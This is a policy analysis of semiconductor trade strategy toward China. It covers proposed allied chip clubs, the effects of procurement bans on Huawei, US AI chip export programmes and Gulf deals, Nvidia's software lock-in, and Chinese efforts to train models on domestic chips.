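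FAS argues that this diversion can lead other governments to join in. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, the European Union, India and Brazil imposed their own. But those governments already had car industries to defend, whereas FAS wants countries with few chip factories to adopt "nursery" tariffs, which would make their companies pay more for chips now in the hope of an industry later. If China retaliated against a partner's exports, the United States would buy the affected goods at a small discount and resell them at home. The United States might be able to afford this for a small country's farm exports, but not for Germany's car exports.

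### A binding agreement on mature chips

Kilcrease and Gertz propose a "chips club", a binding agreement among the United States, Europe, Japan and other partners. According to industry estimates that they cite, the United States accounts for about 25 per cent of the final consumption of chips and the European Union for 20 per cent. Together with Japan and other allies, they could form a much larger market than any one government's purchases. Members would make three commitments on procurement:

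- Each government would keep a rule that lets it bar mature chips made or packaged in China from its purchases.
- No government would shut other members' chips out of its procurement market.
- Defence ministries would buy chips only from member countries, unless none could supply what they needed.

The second commitment would let a Japanese chipmaker compete for American and European orders in return for Japan's refusal to buy from China. It would also limit a common risk in government purchasing, which is that a supplier may charge a very high price or give up if an army demands a special chip that no commercial customer wants. Several governments with the same requirement are more likely than one to keep a supplier in business.

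Procurement is the smallest part of the proposal. Members would also restrict Chinese chips in privately owned critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They would adopt a common tariff on Chinese mature chips and admit mature chips from other members duty-free. They would notify each other of subsidies and restrict investment in Chinese chip factories. The tariff is meant to limit China's market share but would still let in some Chinese chips.

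Recent American policy has made such an agreement harder to reach. In response to an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, Kilcrease and Gertz urged the government to concentrate its tariffs on China. In November the government proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including 15 per cent on the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chips from the 13 economies other than China would be exempt, but National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the government might impose tariffs of 20 to 25 per cent on several allies if they fail to satisfy it.

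Washington has also been offering allies access to its market in exchange for investment, one country at a time. The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that do not invest in the United States. Taiwan has secured duty-free access up to a quota and a maximum tariff of 15 per cent beyond it, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. South Korea has a promise of terms no worse than those of comparable countries. An ally that has already secured access by investing gains less from a club whose main reward is tariff-free trade.

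### When one member leaves

An example shows why the agreement would need to be binding. Suppose a Chinese chip costs $10, and a trusted chip costs $12 after its makers have produced 100 million. The world buys 100 million such chips a year, of which Country A buys 20 per cent, B 12 per cent and C 8 per cent. All three agree to buy only trusted chips, at cost, until the price falls to $10.

If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, the trusted chip reaches $10 when total output Q, in millions, satisfies:

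12 × (Q/100)^(−0.322) = 10

This gives a Q of about 176 million, so the three countries have to buy 76 million chips. At 40 million a year, that takes 1.9 years. They pay an average of 88 cents extra per chip, or $67 million in all. Now suppose A drops out before the first delivery.

| | All three take part | A drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the trusted chip costs $10 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
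| Extra cost to A | $33 million | $0 |
| Extra cost to B | $20 million | $40 million |
| Extra cost to C | $13 million | $27 million |

If A stays out, the total bill stays the same because the makers still need to produce the same number of chips. B and C each pay twice as much, and A can buy the trusted chip at $10 once they have finished paying. Staying out is most tempting at the beginning, because a group with all three members pays about four-fifths of the total extra cost in the first year. A country that leaves after that has already paid most of its share.

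The result is worse if the Chinese chip also gets cheaper. If its price falls by 3 per cent a year, the three countries together still catch up in just under four years. Without A, the trusted chip's price disadvantage shrinks to about 12 per cent after five or six years and then grows again, so B and C never catch up and would have to pay extra forever or give up.

Group size matters even more for governments that rely on their own purchases. A group with 1 per cent of the market would need 76 years to buy 76 million chips, even if the Chinese price stayed constant. This is why Kilcrease and Gertz need tariffs as well as procurement. In the example, a common 20 per cent tariff would raise the price of the Chinese chip to $12 for private buyers too, though they would bear the extra cost.

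The example probably overstates the club's benefits. Manufacturers have already made billions of many types of mature chip, so doubling total output again could take years, and the 20 per cent learning rate comes from memory chips of the 1970s and 1980s. However, B and C could punish A for leaving by putting their tariff on its chips. That would give a country with large chip exports a strong reason to stay, though a country that only buys chips would have much less to lose.

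Protection can also benefit suppliers nobody intended to help. After the 1986 US-Japan agreement raised chip prices, South Korean and Taiwanese companies took the chance to enter the market. A club might welcome that result if the new suppliers were in member countries. Otherwise, India or Malaysia could profit from the higher prices while still buying Chinese chips.

### The European preference

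Europe might prefer a procurement club of its own. *A New Economic Security Consensus* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026) describes a debate over "European preference", under which companies would receive public money and large contracts only if a certain share of the product's value came from within the European Union. Governments could set minimum local content, reject suppliers that create too much dependence, or require environmental standards that are easier for European factories to meet.

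By March 2026 this had not become law for chips. The European Commission had proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act, which would create a similar framework for clean technology, and was still preparing its revision of the 2022 EU Chips Act. Such proposals need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, some of which oppose the idea. Companies might also avoid complicated local-content rules by investing in the United States, which offers large rewards for building factories.

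Duchâtel and Sel, writing for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, favour a simpler list of trusted suppliers, which foreign companies could join by investing in Europe and strengthening its supply chains. Such a list could be compatible with the chips club, unlike a strict preference for European products, which would exclude American and Korean chips along with Chinese ones.

### What happened to Huawei

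Huawei is the best test of exclusion, because governments both refused to buy its telecom equipment and cut off its supply of chips. The refusals came gradually. Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018. Section 889 stopped US agencies from buying its equipment in August 2019, and from hiring contractors that used it a year later. Britain decided in July 2020 to ban its operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after that year and to make them remove what they had by the end of 2027. Sweden followed in October 2020. Many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America never imposed a ban.

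These decisions were expensive for the buyers. The British government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In the United States, small rural operators needed about $5 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and authorised the rest only in December 2024. China also retaliated, and the Swedish company Ericsson lost most of its share of China Mobile's 5G orders in 2021.

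The supply cut-off began when Huawei was added to the Entity List in May 2019, but became severe only when BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule in May and August 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The cut-off affected Huawei's phones as well as its network equipment, in every country where it sold them. Suppliers lost Huawei's business, while foreign network operators did not have to replace any equipment immediately.

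Huawei's annual reports show what happened to its revenue at home and abroad, in billions of yuan.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 372 | 507 | 585 | 413 | 615 |
| Other countries | 349 | 352 | 307 | 224 | 247 |

In 2020 Huawei's foreign revenue fell by 13 per cent while its Chinese revenue rose by 15 per cent. This is consistent with foreign exclusions working, but Huawei's new phones had also lost Google's apps because of the 2019 export controls, and the pandemic reduced sales of many products.

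The supply cut-off caused most of the fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021. Revenue dropped by 29 per cent in China and 27 per cent elsewhere, and foreign procurement bans cannot have caused the losses in China. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, while revenue from network operators fell by only 7 per cent. Part of the consumer decline came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, but Huawei sold it because it could not get enough components.

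The bans aimed at the network business, which earned 294 billion yuan in 2018 and 282 billion in 2021. Huawei had stockpiled chips for its base stations, and China was building 5G networks quickly. Orders at home could have hidden large losses in Europe, so the bans may still have hurt the business. They more clearly achieved their original purpose of keeping Huawei's equipment out of particular networks, which did not depend on harming the company.

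The new American controls on supply to Huawei also led Britain to restrict demand. In January 2020, Britain had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of some parts of its 5G networks. It reversed that decision after the controls because its cyber-security agency concluded that Huawei would have to use unfamiliar components whose safety the agency could not assure.

By 2024 Huawei earned more in China than it had before the cut-off, helped by phone chips that SMIC had been making since 2023, but its foreign revenue was still 30 per cent below the 2019 level. Exclusions may last longer than supply restrictions, because a company can find another supplier but cannot return to a British network until the government lifts the ban. However, Huawei's phones also still lacked Google's apps, so the revenue figures do not isolate the effect of the exclusions.

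### How much carries over to AI accelerators

Because Huawei exports so few AI accelerators, allied governments would lose almost nothing by refusing to buy Chinese ones, but the refusal would also have little effect. Section 5949 would already cover an Ascend chip made by SMIC, and apparently a cloud service that ran on one.

The law could affect Chinese accelerators indirectly through memory. CXMT gains income and manufacturing experience from ordinary DRAM, which can help it make HBM for Huawei. Keeping its chips out of foreign laptops and servers could slow its progress on HBM. While memory is scarce, however, CXMT can sell to Chinese companies instead, so the effect would be small until the shortage ended.

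American tariffs on accelerators would mainly affect the wrong buyers, since most of the chips come from Taiwan and go to American companies. The 25 per cent national-security tariff exempts imports for US data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the exemption let in $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026 and that the government might reconsider it. A 25 per cent tariff on those imports would have cost about $36 billion, and China would have paid none of it.

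A different difficulty with purchase guarantees is that private companies already provide them on a much larger scale. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers includes multi-year memory contracts, and a memory maker can borrow against such a contract much as it could against a government's promise. Duchâtel and Sel put US federal AI contracts at no more than €3.8 billion a year. That is less than 1 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

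A guarantee would be more useful, but very expensive, if AI investment collapsed. If Nvidia's largest cloud customers cut their orders by a quarter, replacing them would cost about $15 billion every three months. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion in factory subsidies would cover about eight months of this. Governments could more realistically protect a single scarce input, such as HBM from a new factory.

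They could also support a small company with a new design, which is closer to what NASA and the Air Force did in the 1960s. The European Union plans to support five "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Duchâtel and Sel want each to reserve part of its capacity for European-designed chips. Even a modest share could be a large order for a start-up, and might help it past the expensive early part of its learning curve. But developers renting this capacity would have to accept unfamiliar software and probably slower chips, so the operator might need to charge them less.

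Backfilling is now a minor problem, but a successful European accelerator would also give China another possible supplier. The United States could probably still block its sale to China, because TSMC or any other advanced manufacturer would use American tools to make it. European governments would then have paid to develop a chip that needed US approval for sale in its largest potential foreign market.

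## Building markets outside China

Market development means increasing demand for a country's products in third countries. For American chips, the aims are to make sellers less dependent on China and to give countries that already use American chips less reason to buy Huawei's. Any extra order from a third country serves the first aim by reducing Nvidia's dependence on Chinese buyers such as Alibaba, but it serves the second only if a Chinese supplier might otherwise have won it.

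In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House set out both to meet foreign demand for AI and to deny adversaries advanced computing power. According to WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025), it called leaving that demand unmet an "unforced error" because allies would turn to rivals.

### How each instrument changes a purchase

Export credit makes a purchase cheaper to finance. A public lender such as the Export-Import Bank of the United States lends to the foreign buyer or guarantees a private loan. A data-centre company that borrows $1 billion for chips at 10 per cent interest, and repays it in five equal yearly instalments, pays $264 million a year. If a guarantee lowers the rate to 6 per cent, it pays $237 million. The saving is equivalent to a 10 per cent discount on the chips, but the seller still receives the full price.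 The taxpayer takes on the risk of default, and chips are poor security for a loan because they lose value quickly as faster ones come out.

Packaging chips, cloud services and models together saves buyers technical work they may not be able to do themselves. A health ministry, for example, may want software that reads scans but have no engineers who can choose processors, secure a network and adapt a model. If an American company supplies the whole system, any one part becomes harder to replace later. If the ministry rents the system as a cloud service, the company also keeps the chips and can end the service.

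Buyers of controlled chips may worry more about getting permission than about price. An agreement between governments settles in advance how many chips a buyer can have and under what security conditions, so the buyer can start building. The seller's government can ask for something in return, such as investment or a break with Chinese suppliers.

Investment in power and data centres removes a physical limit on how many chips a country can use. A GB300-class Nvidia chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 200 megawatts. A country without that much spare electricity cannot use them all, even if it can borrow on good terms to buy them.

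### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, it is meant to promote American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. It is now officially called the American SI Exports Program, because US agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI under a later executive order.

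Companies apply as a consortium with one lead member. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists five layers a standing consortium must offer: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Foreign companies can join unless they are Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled. Each proposal must name a target country or region and the foreign competitors there. Proposals have a better chance where the buyer might otherwise choose Chinese technology.

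The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value is American. TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, so whether a package meets that threshold could depend heavily on how officials value Nvidia's design work.

The department received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, and on 16 November it chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the list as a "menu" that American commercial diplomats will show to foreign buyers. The chosen packages get faster export-licence reviews and priority when the department refers projects for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for a single deal without offering all five layers.

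A place on the list does not guarantee a company any orders, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out. The programme's effect will depend on whether it wins sales that would not have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could become a way of approving deals the industry would pursue regardless. This seems a real danger while chips are scarce, since Microsoft does not need diplomatic help to find customers for computing power it cannot supply fast enough. Help with financing would matter more in a poorer country that commercial lenders avoid.

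### Chip agreements in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, but the US government used to block large chip sales to them because it feared the chips would reach China. It now has arrangements with three Gulf states.

| Country | Chips announced | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 GB300-class chips for G42, approved in 2025 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 need no licence until 6 April 2027 |
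| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300-class chips for Humain, approved in 2025 | A licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | 100,000 for the state company QAI and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate |

The UAE has the best terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a group of close allies and exempted named buyers from licensing. They include eight American companies building there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). After April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either be American companies or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The rule does not define what becoming American involves. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since added a licence requirement for Emirati companies outside the approved group.

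Selling more chips was only one reason for the July decision. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department also cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investment in the United States. The United States can therefore grant chip access in return for other benefits, and a country with less to offer may not get similar terms.

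The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets conditions on physical and remote access and requires data centres to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance.

Deliveries have been slower than announcements. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The US government approved the first 35,000 that November. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery on 8 May 2026 without giving the number of chips, and said the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi would open "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official as first AI chips* (2026). That would be 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, enough to power about 100,000 chips.

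Limited power could also delay Qatar's use of its 300,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need about 600 megawatts, while the whole Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction. War is a further risk, and licences do not address it. In March 2026 attacks damaged two Amazon data-centre sites in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore some of the data held there.

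Much of this demand comes from American companies locating their computing abroad. American companies will operate the data centres that take two-thirds of Qatar's chips. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If that customer would otherwise have built in Texas, Nvidia has gained a site with electricity but no new buyer. The Gulf data centres could still win new customers by serving nearby countries in Asia and Africa.

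The quantities are also too small to replace Chinese demand. Qatar's 300,000 chips, spread over two years, come to 150,000 a year, or about 2.5 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for that year.

Efforts to build markets outside China have so far concentrated on accelerators, whose sellers need China least. Toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron benefit only if Gulf orders for accelerators lead TSMC or a memory maker to expand, and those orders add little demand for the mature-node machines that Chinese factories buy.

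### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 as a partnership to secure the materials, chips, energy and infrastructure that AI requires. The UAE became the ninth signatory in January 2026, after the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union as further members by June, but does not list Taiwan.

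The partnership still rested on declarations of principles, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). In June, 35 signatories endorsed a declaration on opportunities in AI. One practical project, Pax Pass, would speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama by approving and checking cargo in advance.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which describes protecting sensitive technology as a shared task. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands, whose export policy matters most for lithography machines, did not sign.

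The declaration proposes five working groups. One would promote the use of AI in important industries, which could increase demand, but none has the job of pooling orders. Pax Silica could still provide a place to negotiate the purchasing rules of a chips club like Kilcrease and Gertz's.

Membership also gives little protection from American controls. The day after Singapore signed the declaration, BIS named it one of five countries with a high risk of chip diversion.

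### The 20 per cent target in Japan

The United States once tried to open a foreign chip market with a numerical target. In the published part of the 1986 Semiconductor Agreement, Japan promised to help foreign companies sell more chips in its market. In a confidential side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the market within five years. American negotiators treated this as a commitment, but the Japanese government regarded it as a forecast.

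Sales grew slowly at first, and Washington enforced the agreement with tariffs. In 1987 it put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, as Bown recounts. It lifted those on $135 million by the end of the year, once it was satisfied that Japanese companies had stopped selling chips too cheaply in other countries. The remaining tariffs, imposed over the lack of market access, stayed until the two governments negotiated a new agreement in 1991. That agreement openly stated the 20 per cent figure and set the end of 1992 as the date for reaching it.

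The target was easier to pursue because buying was concentrated. Ten Japanese companies accounted for half of the country's chip consumption and 80 per cent of its production. The government could press those ten to buy more foreign chips, though this meant buying from their competitors.

The two governments measured the foreign share by who owned the seller, so a chip that Texas Instruments made in Japan counted as foreign, as did one from Samsung. They used two formulas, and the Japanese one produced a higher figure because it included chips that foreign computer companies such as IBM made for their own use.

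By the American formula, the foreign share was around 9 per cent in 1986 and 14 per cent in 1991. It reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, just in time. It then slipped below 20 per cent for most of 1993 before rising to about 25 per cent in 1995.

Supporters credited the target, and in 1992 the economist Laura Tyson defended the agreement as a way to increase trade with a market that ordinary tariff cuts had failed to open. Pressure from Washington also led Japanese companies to include foreign suppliers earlier, while designing new products. Critics of managed trade pointed instead to changes in demand. Japanese manufacturers were making more personal computers, which needed Intel's processors, while sales of the consumer electronics that used mostly Japanese chips were weak. South Korean memory makers were also becoming more competitive.

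The timing fits both explanations. The share rose by about five percentage points in the five years before the 1991 agreement and by six in the next year and a half, which suggests that the public deadline mattered. But it kept rising well after Japan had met the target, as one would expect if buyers increasingly wanted foreign chips anyway.

The Gulf agreements face a different obstacle from the one in Japan, where customers of strong domestic chipmakers had to be persuaded to buy elsewhere. Qatar has no accelerator industry to protect and already wants Nvidia's chips, so the main limit on sales there was Washington's own licensing policy. A purchase target would make more sense in a country where Huawei was already established, but few countries export as much to the United States as Japan did in 1986, so the threat of tariffs might not be enough to enforce the target.

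### Chinese demand in South-East Asian orders

Japan's target classified sales by the seller's nationality, but judging whether Nvidia depends less on China requires tracing the final customer's nationality. If a Malaysian data centre earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, its next order of Nvidia chips depends on ByteDance's plans and on whether Washington lets it keep ByteDance as a customer, even though the data centre appears to be a new market.

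Chinese companies are the largest group of data-centre customers in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that UDN summarises. High hardware prices in China give them good reason to rent there. The same report says a B300 system that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China.

Some of the orders came more openly from Chinese companies. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If that figure is right, Washington refused these two companies about three times as many chips as it has announced for the three Gulf states.

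In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The requirement covers only future contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Sales staff passed it on orally, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. 世界新聞網's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites a report by The Information that the requirement was still guidance and not a binding rule. Earlier in the year, Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers that more than halved the number of its eligible customers in Asia.

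Suppose a data-centre company earns $60 million a year from Chinese customers and $40 million from others, and its whole business has to meet the requirement. If it keeps all its Chinese customers, it must raise its revenue from others to $62.4 million, an increase of 56 per cent. If it cannot find any new customers, it must cut its Chinese revenue to $38.4 million, which reduces its total revenue by 22 per cent. An unnamed Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

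The 51 per cent figure may reflect legal caution. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that, in BIS's view, an older control already applied if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. A data centre that met Nvidia's requirement would avoid that control, but could still need a licence under the rule that BIS introduced later in November. For example, Chinese companies renting 49 per cent of a data centre's 10,000 B300 chips would be using 4,900, about 22 times as many as the new rule allows without a licence.

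The new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil apply even to a data centre with no Chinese customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts American buyers, which makes diversion easier to police but also steers sales away from the local companies that market development is meant to win over.

The Commerce Department announced this rule on the same day as the 33 export consortia. A consortium selling to a Thai company might now need a licence, which the export programme would help it get faster. The two policies can work together if BIS quickly approves genuine local customers and refuses companies that mainly serve Chinese developers. If reviews are slow, much of the burden will fall on honest buyers.

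### Would strict conditions send buyers to Huawei?

Responding to a report about its 51 per cent requirement, Nvidia said that if the world's clouds relied on foreign chips, foreign companies would build the models and applications too. A cloud company that cannot predict whether Washington will renew its licence may accept a slower chip whose supply seems safer.

Chips and models are less closely tied than Nvidia suggests. Customers anywhere can run a Chinese open-weight model on American hardware, so keeping Huawei's chips out of a country would not stop people there from using Chinese models.

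The opposite view is that Huawei has too few chips to exploit the opportunity. The sales efforts that became public in 2025 were small. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to use 3,000 Ascend chips. The government withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered low thousands of chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In November, Huawei said it would bring the Ascend 950 to South Korea in 2026. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, earned almost all its revenue in China in 2024.

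These offers came before Huawei began producing its newest chips in large numbers, so its later exports may be larger. But 3,000 chips would be only 0.2 per cent of the 1.5 million Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. To match Qatar's 300,000 chips, assuming they are typical of what Nvidia sells, Huawei would need about 1.8 million of its own, more than a year's output, and would have to divert them from Chinese developers already waiting for chips.

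Huawei can reach foreign customers without exporting many chips. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Bloomberg reported that the company was also offering foreign customers remote use of its large systems in China. Those systems are scarce too, and a foreign government may not want its data processed in China. American pressure, including BIS's warning against Ascend chips, also deters customers. An analyst told EnterpriseAM that G42 has divested from Huawei.

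Until about 2028, a South-East Asian company that cannot get Nvidia's chips is more likely to build less computing capacity than to switch to Huawei. The companies hit hardest rent chips to Chinese developers, who go abroad mainly to use Nvidia's, so these companies are unlikely to want Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's warning that buyers will switch to Huawei becomes more plausible around 2030, when Huawei could make several times as many chips as it does now.

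Lock-in makes early sales important. A Thai or Brazilian company that builds its software around Nvidia's platform in 2027 will find it costly to move to Huawei in 2030, whereas one that spent those years waiting for a licence to buy Nvidia chips will be free to choose either. Washington risks less by being strict with data centres that serve Chinese developers, since Huawei cannot yet replace what they lose. It has more to lose by delaying companies with local customers, because their demand could last.

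## Technical standards as a condition of sale

A Thai company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips has in effect adopted a technical standard, because any rival chip now has to run that software or the company has to rewrite it. Governments also set technical standards, and these can steer buyers towards one supplier without banning another. Three kinds matter for AI hardware:

- Compatibility standards determine which products work together. They include programming software and the links between chips, and they favour whatever fits the equipment a buyer already has.
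- Security standards require proof of something about a chip, such as which factory made it or which country it is in. They favour suppliers that can provide the proof.
- Performance thresholds set a minimum or maximum, such as the amount of computation a chip must do for each watt of power. Chips on the wrong side of the line lose the sale.

### How software keeps customers with Nvidia

Most AI developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which relies on Nvidia's CUDA software to run operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. To use an Ascend chip, a developer replaces CUDA with Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Common operations often need few changes, but large developers also write their own routines for more speed on a particular chip, and they have to rewrite these. They must then check that the new version gives the same results and does not fail weeks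 into a training run.

The links between chips create a similar problem. Nvidia's chips exchange data within a rack over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which Huawei's chips can't use. A company with a half-finished Nvidia cluster therefore can't complete it with Huawei's Ascend chips and run the whole cluster as one fast system.

Economists call the cost of such a change a switching cost. Suppose an established chip costs $25,000 and a rival chip with the same performance costs $20,000. A developer needs 1,000 chips and would have to spend $10 million on new software to use the rival chip.

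| | Established chip | Rival chip, one company pays for the software | Rival chip, ten companies share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $25 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| New software | $0 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Total per company | $25 million | $30 million | $21 million |

Each rival chip costs $5,000 less, so buying 2,000 of them saves enough to cover the new software. Switching to the rival chip saves money overall if ten companies share the software cost, but not if one company pays all of it.

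A small company has no reason to switch first, since it would pay $5 million more than if it stayed with the established chip. A developer that needs 10,000 chips would save $50 million on hardware and could easily pay for the software on its own. If it then published its code, smaller companies could switch at little cost.

Sharing software does not help if the rival chip is too slow. If each rival chip did only 70 per cent as much work as the established chip, the developer would need about 1,430 rival chips, at a cost of $28.6 million. The developer would do better to stay with the established chip even if the software were free.

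DeepSeek has begun to act like the large developer in this example. In early December 2026 it published a version of DeepInfer, its software for running trained models, for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* quotes an analyst who said that small teams would no longer have to start from scratch. DeepSeek says the system already serves large numbers of users and earns 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, but no independent source has confirmed those figures. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* says that a company would still need other components, such as software to balance the load between machines, to run a full online service.

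*Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, published the software for its Zhenwu chips in July. But work on Alibaba's platform does not carry over fully to Huawei's, so China's developers may have to repeat some of the work of switching. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek can choose between suppliers and avoid being locked in to Huawei.

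### Whether Chinese chips can train a leading model

Lock-in is harder to escape in training than in inference. For inference, a company can spread its users' requests over many small groups of chips, but training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and one fault can stop them all. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

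The public claims about DeepSeek's earlier models cover only part of the training process. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In June, the Shenzhen government said a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips was used to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training usually takes far less computation than pretraining, the stage before it.

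DeepSeek's next model, V5, would be stronger evidence if the company pretrained it on Huawei's chips. People familiar with the matter said in November that DeepSeek had been doing so, Hindustan Times reported. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described full training on those chips as a plan for 2027. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek has so far done only trial runs.

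DeepSeek had not released V5 by early December. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that three V5 names had appeared in the company's published code, but DoNews' *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* explained that they came from a test file. One of them required version 99 of a program that had only reached version 0.2, so the names may be placeholders.

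Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors on 19 November that the company was training its next-generation Qwen model on T-Head's chips. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that he expected the chips to fully support training on the largest scale only by the first quarter of 2027. The current work may therefore be smaller or still depend partly on other chips. Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so Wu may have meant a later model. He had a reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, as IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) reported.

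T-Head's newest chip, the V900, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba calls it the most powerful AI chip in China, but Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the company has not published the chip's computing speed.

China's leading developers have continued to rely on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially in early training, according to Hindustan Times. CUDA is one possible reason, but Nvidia's chips are also faster, and developers could rent them abroad in large clusters. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent as much computing power as the largest American one. If a developer already has good software for Ascend chips and still trains on Nvidia's, the hardware is probably the reason.

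On this evidence, Nvidia's software lock-in is already weakening for inference and is likely to weaken for training over the next few years. Renewed American sales would not fully reverse this, because a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips can keep using that software. The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent therefore becomes weaker as more developers switch.

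### Proof of location and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to allow exports of advanced AI chips only if they have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory, so that sellers can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

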